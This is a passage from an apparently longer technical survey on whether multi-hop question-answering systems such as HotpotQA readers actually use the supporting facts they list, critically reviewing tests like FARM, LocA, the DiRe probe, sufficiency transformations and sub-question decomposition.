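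The combined score is hard to interpret without the two rates behind it. If 77.06% of answers changed regardless of which sentences were deleted, the list would tell us nothing about what mattered, yet FARM would still be 43.5%. The two deletions are also unequal. A HotpotQA question has about 2.4 gold supporting facts on average, so deleting four listed sentences will often remove the entire list. Deleting four unlisted ones leaves most of the other text in place, and the 16.39% probably understates how much the reader relied on text outside its list. (Schuff and colleagues chose four because they took it to be the largest number of gold sentences for any question, although the Malfunkshun question has five.)

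### The answer-location score

Their second score, LocA, checks for silent facts by looking at where the answer was found. If I is the number of answers inside listed sentences, O the number outside them and A the total number of answers,

LocA = (I / A) / (1 + O / A) = I / (A + O).

For the reader by Qi and colleagues, 67.48% of answers were inside the list of supporting facts and 11.55% were outside it, so LocA is 0.6748 / 1.1155, or 60.5%. The two shares don't add up to 100% because some answers come from article titles, which can't be listed as supporting facts. For the original HotpotQA reader, 22.60% of answers were outside the list and LocA was 44.8%.

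A reader can get a good LocA without being selective. In 2022, Schuff and colleagues tested an artificial system that gives the correct answer and lists every sentence in all ten paragraphs. Its LocA was 1.00, but its joint F1 was only 0.12. Among systems from the HotpotQA leaderboard, LocA was 0.97 for HGN, 0.95 for AMGN and 0.77 for IRC, so later systems seem to leave out the answer sentence much less often. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2020 ones, because the researchers no longer knew where each system had found its answer, so they searched the listed sentences for the answer's text. This method counts an answer taken from an unlisted sentence as inside the list if the same words also appear in a listed sentence.

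### Two ways of tying the answer to the list

In the 2020 paper, Schuff and colleagues also tried to connect the reader's two outputs more tightly. One approach changes the reader's architecture and the other changes its loss.

The new architecture, Select and Forget, makes two sets of vectors from the question and the text, one for choosing sentences and one for answering. The reader first chooses sentences, then sets the answering vectors of every unselected sentence to zero, so the answer layers use only the remaining vectors.

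The other approach, a coupling regularizer, adds this term to the loss:

J = p_a (1 − p_e) c₁ + (1 − p_a) [p_e c₂ + (1 − p_e) c₃].

Here p_a and p_e are the probabilities that the reader assigns to the gold answer and to the gold supporting facts. The penalty is zero for a right answer with the gold list, c₁ for a right answer with a different list, c₂ for a wrong answer with the gold list, and c₃ for a wrong answer with a different list. For better numerical stability, the researchers replaced the product of sentence probabilities in p_e with a sum. They tried random values of the constants in 100 runs and selected the model whose answers most often fell inside its list.

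The table compares the reader by Qi and colleagues with the three variants on the development set. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Qi and colleagues' reader | Select and Forget | Regularizer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 | 63.56 | 60.60 |
| Supporting-fact F1 | 79.34 | 80.07 | 75.60 | 77.53 |
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 | 49.66 | 48.99 |
| Answers changed, listed sentences deleted | 77.06 | 86.05 | 81.69 | 84.58 |
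| Answers changed, others deleted | 16.39 | 13.91 | 11.41 | 10.36 |
| FARM(4) | 66.20 | 75.54 | 73.32 | 76.64 |
| Answers outside the list | 11.55 | 1.53 | 6.89 | 1.01 |
| LocA | 60.49 | 70.60 | 67.92 | 75.56 |

All three variants score higher on FARM and LocA, and all three lose joint F1. Select and Forget gives up almost four points of answer F1. The regularizer hardly affects the answers but lowers supporting-fact F1, and using both methods gives the best coupling scores and the worst joint F1. A team aiming for the top of the HotpotQA leaderboard, which ranks systems by joint F1, would have rejected all three. (The same researchers tested whether the variants help people judge answers, which is a separate question taken up later.)

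The regularizer's improvement is less impressive than it looks because the predicted lists of supporting facts also grew. Precision on supporting facts fell from 78.01 to 66.79 while recall rose from 85.26 to 93.26. These averages imply lists about 40% longer than the gold ones, compared with about 9% longer before. The formula helps explain the growth, since p_e depends only on the gold sentences and the added term therefore does not penalize extra ones. A longer list is more likely to contain the answer, which raises LocA. It also gives the experimenter more sentences to delete, up to the limit of four, which can raise FARM.

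The regularizer also falls short of its stated purpose. Schuff and colleagues object that the ordinary loss pushes a reader towards the gold list even when its answer is wrong and a different list would explain the mistake better. But with the best constants they found (4.96, 2.02 and 3.10), the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.02 with the gold list and 3.10 with any other, so the new term still pushes the reader towards the gold list.

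The evidence for Select and Forget is stronger. Its precision and recall on supporting facts barely changed, at 78.84 and 85.45, so longer lists can't explain the rise in FARM from 66.20 to 75.54. Deleting the listed sentences does change its answers more often.

Schuff and colleagues go further and say that the architecture ensures that the reader uses only information in the list to predict the answer. This is too strong, because the reader zeroes the vectors of unselected sentences after its recurrent and attention layers have mixed information across the text. If it selects sentence 1 of the Malfunkshun example and drops sentence 7, the vectors for sentence 1 may still carry information from sentence 7.

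In their own results, deleting up to four unlisted sentences changed 13.91% of Select and Forget's answers, only slightly fewer than the 16.39% for the reader it was meant to improve on. Some of this may come from the selection step, which reads the whole text and might choose different sentences when others are deleted, but even then the unlisted sentences helped determine the answer.

They also measured accuracy when the selection was wrong. Select and Forget got 50.4% of answers exactly right when it listed all the gold sentences and 20.6% when it listed none. The reader by Qi and colleagues got 51.5% and 25.8%. Select and Forget's larger drop is consistent with it depending more on its list. Still, it is odd that it got a fifth of the answers right without any gold sentences. Leaked information, lucky yes/no guesses, or equally good evidence in other sentences could explain this. Cases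 with no gold sentences made up only 1.8% of its predictions, or about 130 questions, so they are weak evidence. A stricter design would delete the unselected sentences before encoding the rest, as some later systems do.

### Unfamiliar text

Deleting sentences removes information, but it also produces text unlike the reader's training data. HotpotQA's training paragraphs nearly always contain the answer. Deleting the listed sentences often removes the answer, and it often removes a paragraph's opening sentence too, because most supporting facts are opening sentences. The reader still has to output something, and its new answer may partly reflect how it handles unusual input.

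Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, measured this effect in text classifiers. They trained some models normally and others on a mixture of complete texts and texts with random words hidden, so that incomplete input would resemble the training data. They searched for the words whose removal lowered each model's confidence the most. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, a random search found words whose removal lowered confidence by an average of 55.78 points in the normally trained models and 31.62 points in the models trained on the mixture.

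Hase and colleagues agree that, for a given trained model, the removal unambiguously caused the change. They object that the model has learned nothing from data about how to treat input with text removed, so its response depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. But people who hear that a word was "important" expect this to reflect something the model learned.

The size of the effect in FARM is hard to judge. Deleting whole sentences leaves readable paragraphs, which should be less disruptive than hiding scattered words. Deleting unlisted sentences is also a partial control, and it changed far fewer answers. But that control usually leaves the answer in the text, so it doesn't show how a reader behaves when the answer is missing.

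Training on incomplete text, as Hase and colleagues did, makes the test fairer and lowers accuracy by only about 0.7 points on average across their six datasets. But it has to happen before anyone uses the model. Another option is to retrain a model after removing the supposedly important words, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that the results then no longer describe the model people are using. If the retrained model still does well, the explanation may have been unfaithful, or the dataset may contain the same information elsewhere.

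### Redundant evidence

Schuff and colleagues expect the answer to change as soon as the first listed sentence is removed, "assuming no redundancy". FARM allows for some redundancy because it removes several sentences together. If the reader lists both sentences that name Andrew Wood, FARM can remove both. FARM doesn't account for the same information appearing outside the list, and HotpotQA's distractor paragraphs are a likely place to find it.

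*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed how much a copy of a fact can hide the effect of removing it from one place. The researchers used long illustrated documents such as financial reports, where a figure in a chart often reappears in the text. Each model got six pages that included both the location marked as gold and at least one copy of the fact. The researchers first covered the gold location and then every location they had found.

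With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 93.8% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when the researchers covered only the gold location, and 53.1% stayed correct when they covered every location of the fact. Across four models, 41% to 56% of the originally correct answers were still correct after the first step but wrong after the second. An experimenter who stopped after the first step would have wrongly concluded that these answers didn't depend on the fact. Each model's sample had only 25 to 32 answers, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with copies, so the percentages don't carry over to HotpotQA.

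Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that people easily confuse. Covering one location where a fact appears tests whether that location was necessary, and covering all of them tests whether the answer depended on the fact, but neither test shows which location the model read. If two sentences both state a fact, a reader may take it from the listed one and still give the same answer when that sentence is deleted.

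Jain and Vedam (2026), in *CUE-R*, found the same thing for multi-hop questions with Qwen-3 8B, a fairly small language model. They took 51 HotpotQA questions for which a search had retrieved at least two gold passages, and removed two gold passages, first separately and then together. For seven of the questions (13.7%), removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both did. One question was about a series of books and had supporting passages on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model identified the series with either passage missing, but named a different series when both were missing.

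This makes the unchanged answers in FARM hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues' reader kept 22.94% of its answers after losing up to four listed sentences. It may have ignored those sentences, found the same information elsewhere, or guessed correctly between "yes" and "no".

### Deleting the answer

A more basic problem with the changed answers is that these readers copy most of their answers from the text. If an experimenter deletes the only sentence that contains the answer, the reader has to give a different one. The change shows that the reader needed the answer sentence, which was already clear, but it shows nothing about the other sentences on the list.

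Like comprehensiveness, FARM therefore does not detect padding. In the Malfunkshun example, a reader that takes the shortcut through sentences 1 and 2 but lists all five gold sentences can pass as easily as one that used all five, because both lose the band's name when sentence 1 is deleted.

The published figures roughly indicate how large this effect could be. For the reader by Qi and colleagues, 67.48% of answers were inside listed sentences, and deleting those sentences changed 77.06% of answers. If the answers inside listed sentences appeared nowhere else and the deletions reached all of them, up to 67.48 of the 77.06 points would have followed automatically from removing the answer. For Select and Forget, the corresponding figures are 71.68% and 86.05%. Some of the remaining changes may reflect real use of the other sentences, but a reader could get a high FARM score by finding the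 answer sentence and never using the one that identifies the bridge entity.

Testing whether the reader used the bridge sentence requires deleting that sentence while leaving the answer in place. Jain and Vedam came close to this by removing one gold passage at a time, which often leaves the answer in the other. Answer F1 fell by 0.205 on average without the first passage, by 0.186 without the second, and by 0.493 without both. They also report that removing both lowered F1 by only 0.046 more, on average, than whichever single removal lowered it more.

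Together these averages imply that the more damaging of the two gold-passage removals lowered the score by about 0.45 on average, while the other raised it by about 0.06. Sorting the removals by their results exaggerates this difference, and 51 questions is a small sample. The model may also have been able to answer some of the questions without the passages, since in a separate test it got 22% of 200 questions right with no passages. But if a question requires two passages and the model has no other source for either fact, removing either passage should lower the score substantially.

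## Testing whether a reader combines the facts it names

A multi-hop question is supposed to make a reader use one fact to find or interpret another, as when the name Andrew Wood leads to the band Malfunkshun. Trivedi and colleagues use the term "disconnected reasoning" for handling each supporting fact separately and then merging the results. A reader that does this can still answer correctly and list the right sentences, so HotpotQA's scores don't show whether it connected the facts. Researchers first looked for this problem by building a reader that could not combine paragraphs.

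### A reader that sees one paragraph at a time

The BERT-based reader in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) processes the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produces a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest no-answer score. This reader had an answer F1 of 67.08 on the development set, compared with 58.28 for HotpotQA's original reader, which processes all ten paragraphs together. The best system the paper lists from the March 2019 leaderboard had 69.76 on the hidden test set.

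One of the researchers' examples asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve was established to protect. The reader is meant to learn from the paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find the older name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in the paragraph on the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can go straight to it. The reader doesn't need most of the question either. When the researchers kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word, F1 fell to 52.13, still surprisingly high.

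People can take the same shortcuts. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with the answer paragraph and the eight distractors, but not the other gold paragraph. The students' average F1 was 82.06, compared with 87.37 for a different group who saw all ten paragraphs. They describe this as people solving over 80% of the questions, but F1 also gives partial credit.

The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions to see why one paragraph was so often enough. They judged that 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 had weak distractors, usually because only one paragraph contained the right type of answer. In 26 cases part of the question was redundant, as in one that asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. Eight were simple questions that one sentence could answer, and four had wrong or ambiguous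 labels. On most comparison questions, by contrast, the single-paragraph reader did little better than chance, because its input never includes both of the things it has to compare.

This shows that shortcuts are common in HotpotQA. A reader with access to all ten paragraphs might still combine the supporting facts instead of taking a shortcut.

### Supplying the whole chain

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, studied readers that can take in several paragraphs. For questions other than comparisons, they identified which gold paragraph contained the answer and which one led to it. They trained and tested each reader once with the answer paragraph alone and once with both gold paragraphs in order. A reader that combines facts should do much better with both paragraphs than with the answer paragraph alone.

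F1 rose only slightly, from 70.00 to 70.75 for HotpotQA's original reader and from 77.86 to 79.15 for BERT. Either the readers could not use the first paragraph or the questions rarely required it.

To separate these explanations, the researchers added a component that compares the answer paragraph word by word with both the question and the first paragraph. With this component, the original reader reached 74.26 when given both paragraphs but stayed at 70.23 when given two copies of the answer paragraph, so the component alone did not account for the gain. BERT reached 80.77 with both paragraphs. The first paragraph evidently contained useful information that the existing readers had missed, but even the improved readers gained only about three or four points from it. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that most bridge questions don't need the first paragraph.

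Unlike deleting text from a trained reader's input, this experiment tested each reader on the kind of input it had trained on, which avoids Hase and colleagues' objection about unfamiliar text. But the experiment compares separately trained readers, so it provides little evidence about how any one of them reached a particular answer. The answer-paragraph condition also has no distractors, which makes guessing by answer type easier than in the ordinary task.

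### Distractors that offer a second answer

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried to block reasoning shortcuts. One HotpotQA question asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the football statistics body IFFHS in 1992. A reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992" without identifying the father as Peter Schmeichel, because no distractor mentions anyone else with such an award. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled bridge questions.

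Their method copies the answer paragraph, replaces the answer with a similar one, such as "World's Best Defender", and replaces the bridge entity with an unrelated title. The fake paragraph matches the end of the question as well as the real one does, but nothing connects it to Kasper Schmeichel. The researchers put four fakes among the distractors for each paragraph containing the answer, and left comparison questions unchanged. They checked 50 altered examples and found none in which a fake paragraph made the original answer wrong.

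They tested the original HotpotQA reader and their own two-step reader, which focuses on different parts of the question in turn and learns to find the bridge entity. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Reader | Ordinary distractors | Fake paragraphs added | Fake paragraphs added, after training on such examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
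| Original, trained on sentence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, trained on sentence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

The original reader lost more than a third of its correct answers. In 96.3% of the cases where its answer changed from right to wrong, the new answer came at least partly from a fake paragraph. This is good evidence that the reader had been matching words near the answer, since a reader that had identified Peter Schmeichel should not have switched to somebody else's award.

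Training on sentence labels reduced the original reader's loss from about 16 points to 9. Jiang and Bansal think the labels made the reader more likely to find the evidence for the first step as well as the answer. But the two-step reader's loss was slightly larger with the labels than without them, which complicates this explanation. After training on fake paragraphs, both readers did clearly better with the labels.

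Readers may have made the recovery in the last column without learning to combine facts. Min and colleagues used real Wikipedia paragraphs as distractors, choosing those that their single-paragraph reader rated most likely to contain an answer. The reader's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84, and training on similar distractors brought it back to 60.10. That reader can't connect paragraphs, so it must have learned to use other cues.

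### The DiRe probe

A single-paragraph reader shows how well a system can do without combining facts. Trivedi and colleagues designed the DiRe probe to estimate, without rebuilding an existing reader, how much of its score could come from disconnected reasoning. The probe gives the reader each part of the evidence separately and checks whether merging the outputs in a simple way produces the right result.

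Let C be the text supplied with a question and S the set of supporting facts in it. Split S into two parts, S₁ and S₂, so that each part has at least one fact and no fact is in both. A reader M meets the condition for disconnected reasoning on a question if, for at least one such split,

M(C without S₁) and M(C without S₂) can be trivially combined into the correct output.

"Trivially combined" means keeping whichever of the two answers the reader gave with more confidence and taking the union of the two lists of supporting facts. Neither operation lets information from one part of the evidence affect how the reader handles the other.

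To apply the probe, an experimenter

1. deletes S₁ from the text, runs the reader, and records its answer, its confidence and the facts it names,
2. restores S₁, deletes S₂, and runs the reader again,
3. keeps the more confident answer and merges the two lists of facts,
4. scores the result against the gold answer and the full gold list,
5. compares this with the reader's score on the complete text and keeps the lower of the two.

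The average of these lower scores is the part of the reader's performance that disconnected reasoning could produce. Subtracting it from the ordinary score leaves the part credited to combining facts. If a reader scores 1 on a question with the complete text and 0.5 on the probe, each part is 0.5. Taking the lower score also prevents a lucky answer on the probe from counting if the reader got the original question wrong.

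For HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues treated each gold paragraph as one fact because the sentence labels were noisy. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n facts into two groups, so two facts can be split only one way. The probe tries every split and uses the one with the highest score, because a reader might connect two facts out of three and handle the third separately.

In their main example, the question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent in 1947. A reader should use the year from one fact to select the other. The table shows how a disconnected reader might behave. Its confidence scores and wrong answer are invented.

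| Fact removed | Answer | Confidence | Fact named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the Cold War | India | 0.84 | India's independence |
| India's independence | Soviet Union | 0.21 | Start of the Cold War |

The answer with the higher confidence is "India", and the merged list contains both supporting facts, so the probe gives full marks for the answer and the facts. But the reader selected "India" without being given the date the Cold War began. It only needed to find a country that gained independence on some date, and the text mentions just one.

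The example also includes a distractor about a war that began in 1950. A reader that usually names two facts might add this distractor when the Cold War fact is missing. The merged list would then have three facts, two of them correct, for an F1 of 0.8.

### How much of the score the probe explained

Trivedi and colleagues applied the probe to XLNet, a 2019 language model that they had trained on HotpotQA. Its answer F1 was 71.9 on the complete text. Disconnected reasoning could account for about 54.4 points, which leaves 17.5 for combining facts. They also rebuilt HotpotQA's original reader, which had a lower answer F1 of 60.2, but the part credited to combining facts was roughly the same.

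The researchers found a similar pattern when they scored answers and supporting paragraphs jointly. XLNet scored 14 points higher than the older reader, but only 3 of those points came from combining facts. They concluded that most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA was in disconnected reasoning.

Because removal creates unfamiliar text, they ran the probe on readers with no extra training, and again after further training on 1% and 5% of the probe examples. The results differed only slightly, so the 17.5, which is based on the average of all three, is unlikely to be an accident of how XLNet reacts to a missing paragraph.

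As a control, they trained a version of XLNet that sees one paragraph at a time. Its answer F1 was 67.4 on HotpotQA and almost the same on the probe, as expected for a reader that can't combine paragraphs. The control shows that the probe detects disconnected reasoning when a model can't reason any other way, but it doesn't show that a reader known to combine facts would get a low score.

Trivedi and colleagues also used the probe to test the dataset itself. They trained XLNet on the probe examples, in which the two gold paragraphs never appear together. It identified the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and the supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. The ordinary XLNet reader, which had both paragraphs available, scored 83.9 on sentences, and Yang and colleagues' original reader scored only 66.66.

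This may be the paper's most important result for anyone who uses supporting sentences as explanations. A reader can find two sentences independently and still produce a list that looks like a chain of reasoning. In the Cold War example, it could select one sentence because it mentions the Cold War and the other because it mentions independence, without comparing the years. A high supporting-fact F1 is therefore little evidence that a reader used one of the facts to find another.

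### Making the reader notice a missing fact

Trivedi and colleagues also proposed a way to make the dataset harder to solve with disconnected reasoning. A reader that connects the Cold War's date to India's independence should detect when the Cold War paragraph is missing, while a disconnected reader has no basis for detecting this and may use the 1950 war instead.

The sufficiency transformation turns each question into three versions by removing the first gold paragraph, the second gold paragraph, or a randomly chosen distractor, so all three have the same number of paragraphs. For each version, the reader must predict whether the text is sufficient to answer the question. If it gets any of the three wrong, it scores zero for the whole question. Otherwise, it receives its usual score on the version with sufficient text.

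A model scored an answer F1 of 59.8 when trained on the ordinary probe and 40.7 on a matching probe for the transformed dataset. The matching probe includes versions with one gold paragraph and versions with neither, and the reader must tell them apart. A reader that can do this can detect whether each fact is present, so it could judge sufficiency by counting facts without relating them to each other. The 19-point drop shows that counting is harder than answering from partial text, but 40.7 is still high.

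The single-paragraph version of XLNet classified a text as sufficient whenever it counted more than one paragraph that looked relevant. It never related one paragraph to another, yet it had an answer F1 of 44.1 on the transformed dataset, down from 67.4 on the original. A moderate score on the transformed dataset is therefore weak evidence that a reader combines facts.

The transformation reduced disconnected reasoning more than fake paragraphs did. When the researchers scored answers and sentences jointly, the probe scored 47 on a dataset with fake paragraphs in the style of Jiang and Bansal, 36 on the transformed dataset and 33 on a dataset that combined both methods. They also checked that scores don't fall merely because three versions give a reader more chances to fail. When they required the right answer on three copies of a question, each missing a different distractor, the results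 barely changed.

Some texts labelled insufficient will still contain enough evidence. In a check of 115 questions, Trivedi and colleagues found two for which a random distractor could replace a gold paragraph. One question asks whether the game designer Greg Costikyan has the same profession as John Dolmayan, and a distractor about the band System of a Down lists Dolmayan as its drummer. The researchers call such cases very rare, but each question has eight distractors, so a rate of 1.7% per distractor would mean about 13% of questions have at least one substitute. Two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers calculate that the substitutes would lower a person's exact-match score by about 6 points, compared with the drop of about 18 that they observed for models.

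### What partial text can and cannot establish

The probe's figure of 17.5 suggests that XLNet could have reached about three-quarters of its score without combining facts from separate parts of the text. It doesn't establish that XLNet did so, because the model might connect the facts when both are present and guess when one is missing.

People can answer without a fact they would otherwise use. Someone who reads both paragraphs in the Cold War example will probably match the years, but the same person would still answer "India" without the Cold War paragraph because no other country fits. In the study by Min and colleagues, students missing one of the gold paragraphs scored only 5.3 F1 points lower than students who had them all. The same kind of subtraction would attribute about 5 points of human performance on bridge questions to combining facts, yet few would conclude that people hardly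 ever connect the paragraphs they read. The comparison is rough, since the two groups were different people and the DiRe probe's question-by-question scoring would give a somewhat higher figure.

The dataset also limits how much combining the probe can detect. Min and colleagues judged that 27% of bridge questions and 45% of comparison questions definitely needed both paragraphs. Comparisons make up about a fifth of the development set, so roughly 31% of all questions definitely need both. Even a perfect reader could answer many of the others from partial text. The 17.5 points are much closer to 31 than to 71.9, but they still suggest that XLNet often failed on questions that required combining facts.

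Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model may behave differently with partial text than with the full text. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It removed evidence from the texts given to language models, which judged whether each text supported a claim. The models often kept their verdicts, but their internal states moved towards those they had when they received the claim with no text. On the SciFact dataset, a measure of alignment with this direction rose from 0.427 to 0.456. The shift is small, but it is consistent with models relying more on memory as evidence disappears. A model could therefore give the same answer before and after the removal for different reasons.

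Background knowledge causes a further problem, which Trivedi and colleagues also recognize. The MuSiQue question about the currency used where Billy Giles died requires the fact that Belfast is in Northern Ireland. A language model that has learned this fact in training can answer correctly without the paragraph that states it. The probe would count its answer as disconnected reasoning, even though the model used every fact required. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the sufficiency transformation is fairer because a model that connects facts has an advantage in judging whether the text is complete. That seems right for a model that relies only on the text, but a model that supplies the missing fact from memory might reasonably label the text sufficient and score zero.

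Redundant evidence can mislead the DiRe probe, as it can other removal tests, because a reader that keeps its answer may have found the removed fact elsewhere in the text. *Jevidence* (2026), which presents a method for finding the evidence behind a model's decision, reports that deleting one piece of text at a time identifies the evidence only when a single deletion lowers the probability of the model's answer.

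### Applying the tests to large language models

Large language models don't need training on HotpotQA to answer its questions, so they have had less opportunity to learn the dataset's shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested whether these models take shortcuts anyway. They removed the paragraph with the bridge information and asked Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023, to answer from the rest. The model scored 44.2 F1 on 5,000 of these examples, compared with 68.7 on 4,174 ordinary ones.

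The model can clearly answer many questions with half the evidence. The size of the gap is less certain, because the samples differ and the same model scored only about 50 on ordinary HotpotQA questions in the paper's other tests. The researchers also used a simpler procedure than the full probe, without merging two outputs.

The fake paragraphs from 2019 no longer lowered scores. Llama-2-13B's F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 with them, and two larger models stayed level or improved slightly. Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote false chains that were harder to reject. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The real paragraphs identify the game as *Spy Hunter* and the remake's creator as Adam Dawes. The fake ones describe a 1983 game by Atari and name a different person as the creator of its 2003 remake. GPT-4 answered correctly with the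 original text but chose the wrong person when the fake paragraphs were added.

These chains lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version, which had four fake paragraphs. The models evidently overlooked details such as the name of the game's developer.

But the errors also hint that some models were following links between paragraphs. If a model handled each paragraph separately, for example by matching keywords, its score should fall by about the same amount whether or not two fake paragraphs belonged to the same story. Llama-2-13B lost 15.2 points when they did and 7.0 when they didn't, and two other open models showed smaller differences in the same direction. GPT-3.5 and a smaller model trained on HotpotQA showed the reverse. The comparison uses different subsets of questions, so it is only suggestive.

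More recent experiments show clearer signs that language models depend on several facts at once. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) placed the relevant documents at different positions in a set of 18, since models tend to overlook text in some positions. Across five models, performance fell to the level expected for whichever fact was hardest to notice. If one easily noticed fact had been enough, moving the other to a position that models tend to overlook should have had little effect on performance. Models that write out their reasoning before answering performed as well with all 18 documents as with only the relevant ones.

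In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave language models including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8-27B different subsets of the evidence for three-hop MuSiQue questions. They filled the gaps with distractors so that the number of paragraphs did not reveal what was missing. Success stayed near zero without the paragraph for the final step. It was high when the models had that paragraph and either one of the others, even though part of the chain was missing.

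This makes it unlikely that the models remembered the final answers. They could have guessed the missing link from the final paragraph, as the single-paragraph readers did in 2019, or already known it. The DiRe probe would treat both cases the same way. *Hi-Q* (2026), a paper on searching for evidence, found that a stronger language model answers a larger share of multi-hop questions from memory, so this ambiguity probably grows as models improve.

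Li and colleagues also found that when the model was given the first two paragraphs of a chain but not the final one, its success rate was 0.06, while its confidence that it had enough evidence was 0.71. The model reported this confidence before answering, whereas the DiRe probe uses confidence in an answer. The mismatch is still a reason for caution about the probe. If a model is overconfident about the wrong half of the evidence, the probe will keep the wrong answer and underestimate how much disconnected reasoning could achieve.

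Training can change how models respond to incomplete evidence. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) used an approach much like the sufficiency transformation. They made four versions of the text for each of 2,400 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, ranging from irrelevant to more than sufficient. A small language model trained only on sufficient texts never declined to answer when evidence was missing, as nothing in its training had taught it to. After training on all four versions with their method, the same model declined in 93.4% of the insufficient cases and was willing to answer in 83.3% of the cases with just enough evidence.

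Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) used a related idea to train fact-checking models in *FactCG*. They generated claims from chains of three or four linked facts in a document, then deleted one link from the document so that it no longer supported the claim. Using a test adapted from DiRe, they report that their model relies more on connected reasoning.

Either kind of training rewards a model for checking that every link is present. As with the original transformation, though, the model could learn to check for each link separately. Sato and colleagues found that their model still had trouble with texts that mention the right people or places but lack the bridge fact. Checking for familiar names would be most likely to fail on these texts.

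## Testing the intermediate step of a two-hop answer

When a system answers a bridge question and lists one sentence from each gold paragraph, the list suggests that the system found the bridge entity in one sentence and used it to find the answer in the other. The DiRe probe estimates how much of its score a system could get without this intermediate step. Other researchers have tested for the step more directly, by asking systems for the bridge entity or by measuring and changing what happens inside a model.

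### Asking the two questions separately

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA's bridge questions into two sub-questions each, to test whether systems could also answer each part by itself. One original question asks in what year Guns N' Roses did a promotion for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The first sub-question asks which film that is (*End of Days*). The second names the film, which is the bridge entity, and asks in what year the band did a promotion for it. The answer, 1999, is also the answer to the full question.

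The researchers used a trained program to find where each question should split, and took the bridge entity from the paragraph titles. Human annotators then checked 1,000 examples, correcting faulty sub-questions and dropping any question that didn't need both steps. But the annotators saw only the two gold paragraphs, so they couldn't rule out shortcuts that work because the distractors are weak.

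Three readers, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, answered the full questions and the sub-questions. One reader correctly answered "1999" to the Guns N' Roses question, but on a sub-question it named the film as *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film described in a distractor. DFGN failed at least one sub-question on 60.4% of the full questions it answered correctly, DecompRC on 50.4% and CogQA on 49.8%. DecompRC did no better than CogQA, even though it works by splitting questions and Tang and colleagues had used its splitting method to write the sub-questions.

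In those figures, an answer counts as wrong if it differs at all from the gold answer, for instance by leaving out "(film)" after a title. The researchers also tried a looser rule, which accepts an answer with an F1 above 0.8, or above 0.6 if one answer contains the other. Under this rule, the failure rates are about 49%, 38% and 39%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that the readers were matching words near the answer instead of going through the bridge entity. This shortcut can explain failures on the first sub-question, but not easily those on the second, which keeps the words the shortcut would match. Under the looser rule, DFGN still failed the second sub-question on about 26% of the full questions it had answered correctly. Readers trained on long questions may do badly on short ones, as Ho and colleagues' results also suggested, and this probably explains some failures on the first sub-question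 too.

The published counts also let us test whether a reader's answers depend on identifying the bridge entity. If they do, the reader should do much worse on the full question when it can't answer the first sub-question. The table shows the percentage of full questions each reader answered correctly, grouped by whether it answered each sub-question correctly under the looser rule.

| Reader | First sub-question right | First wrong | Second sub-question right | Second wrong |
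| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFGN | 75 | 65 | 88 | 46 |
| DecompRC | 79 | 73 | 92 | 42 |
| CogQA | 70 | 60 | 85 | 29 |

When readers fail the first sub-question, their scores on the full question are only 6 to 11 points lower. The drop is far larger when they fail the second, but much of that is expected because the second sub-question and the full question have the same answer. Either the readers often didn't need the bridge entity, or asking for it separately is a poor test of whether they used it.

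### Failing the first step while using the first document

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026) suggests that the second possibility is a real concern. The researchers started with Tang and colleagues' questions and discarded any that the models they were testing could answer with one of the gold documents missing. This excludes most shortcuts through a single document. They translated the rest from English into French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese, so that the question and the two documents could be in different languages.

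One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second says she was chief of protocol. The researchers put the full question and both sub-questions to Gemma-3-27B, an open language model from Google.

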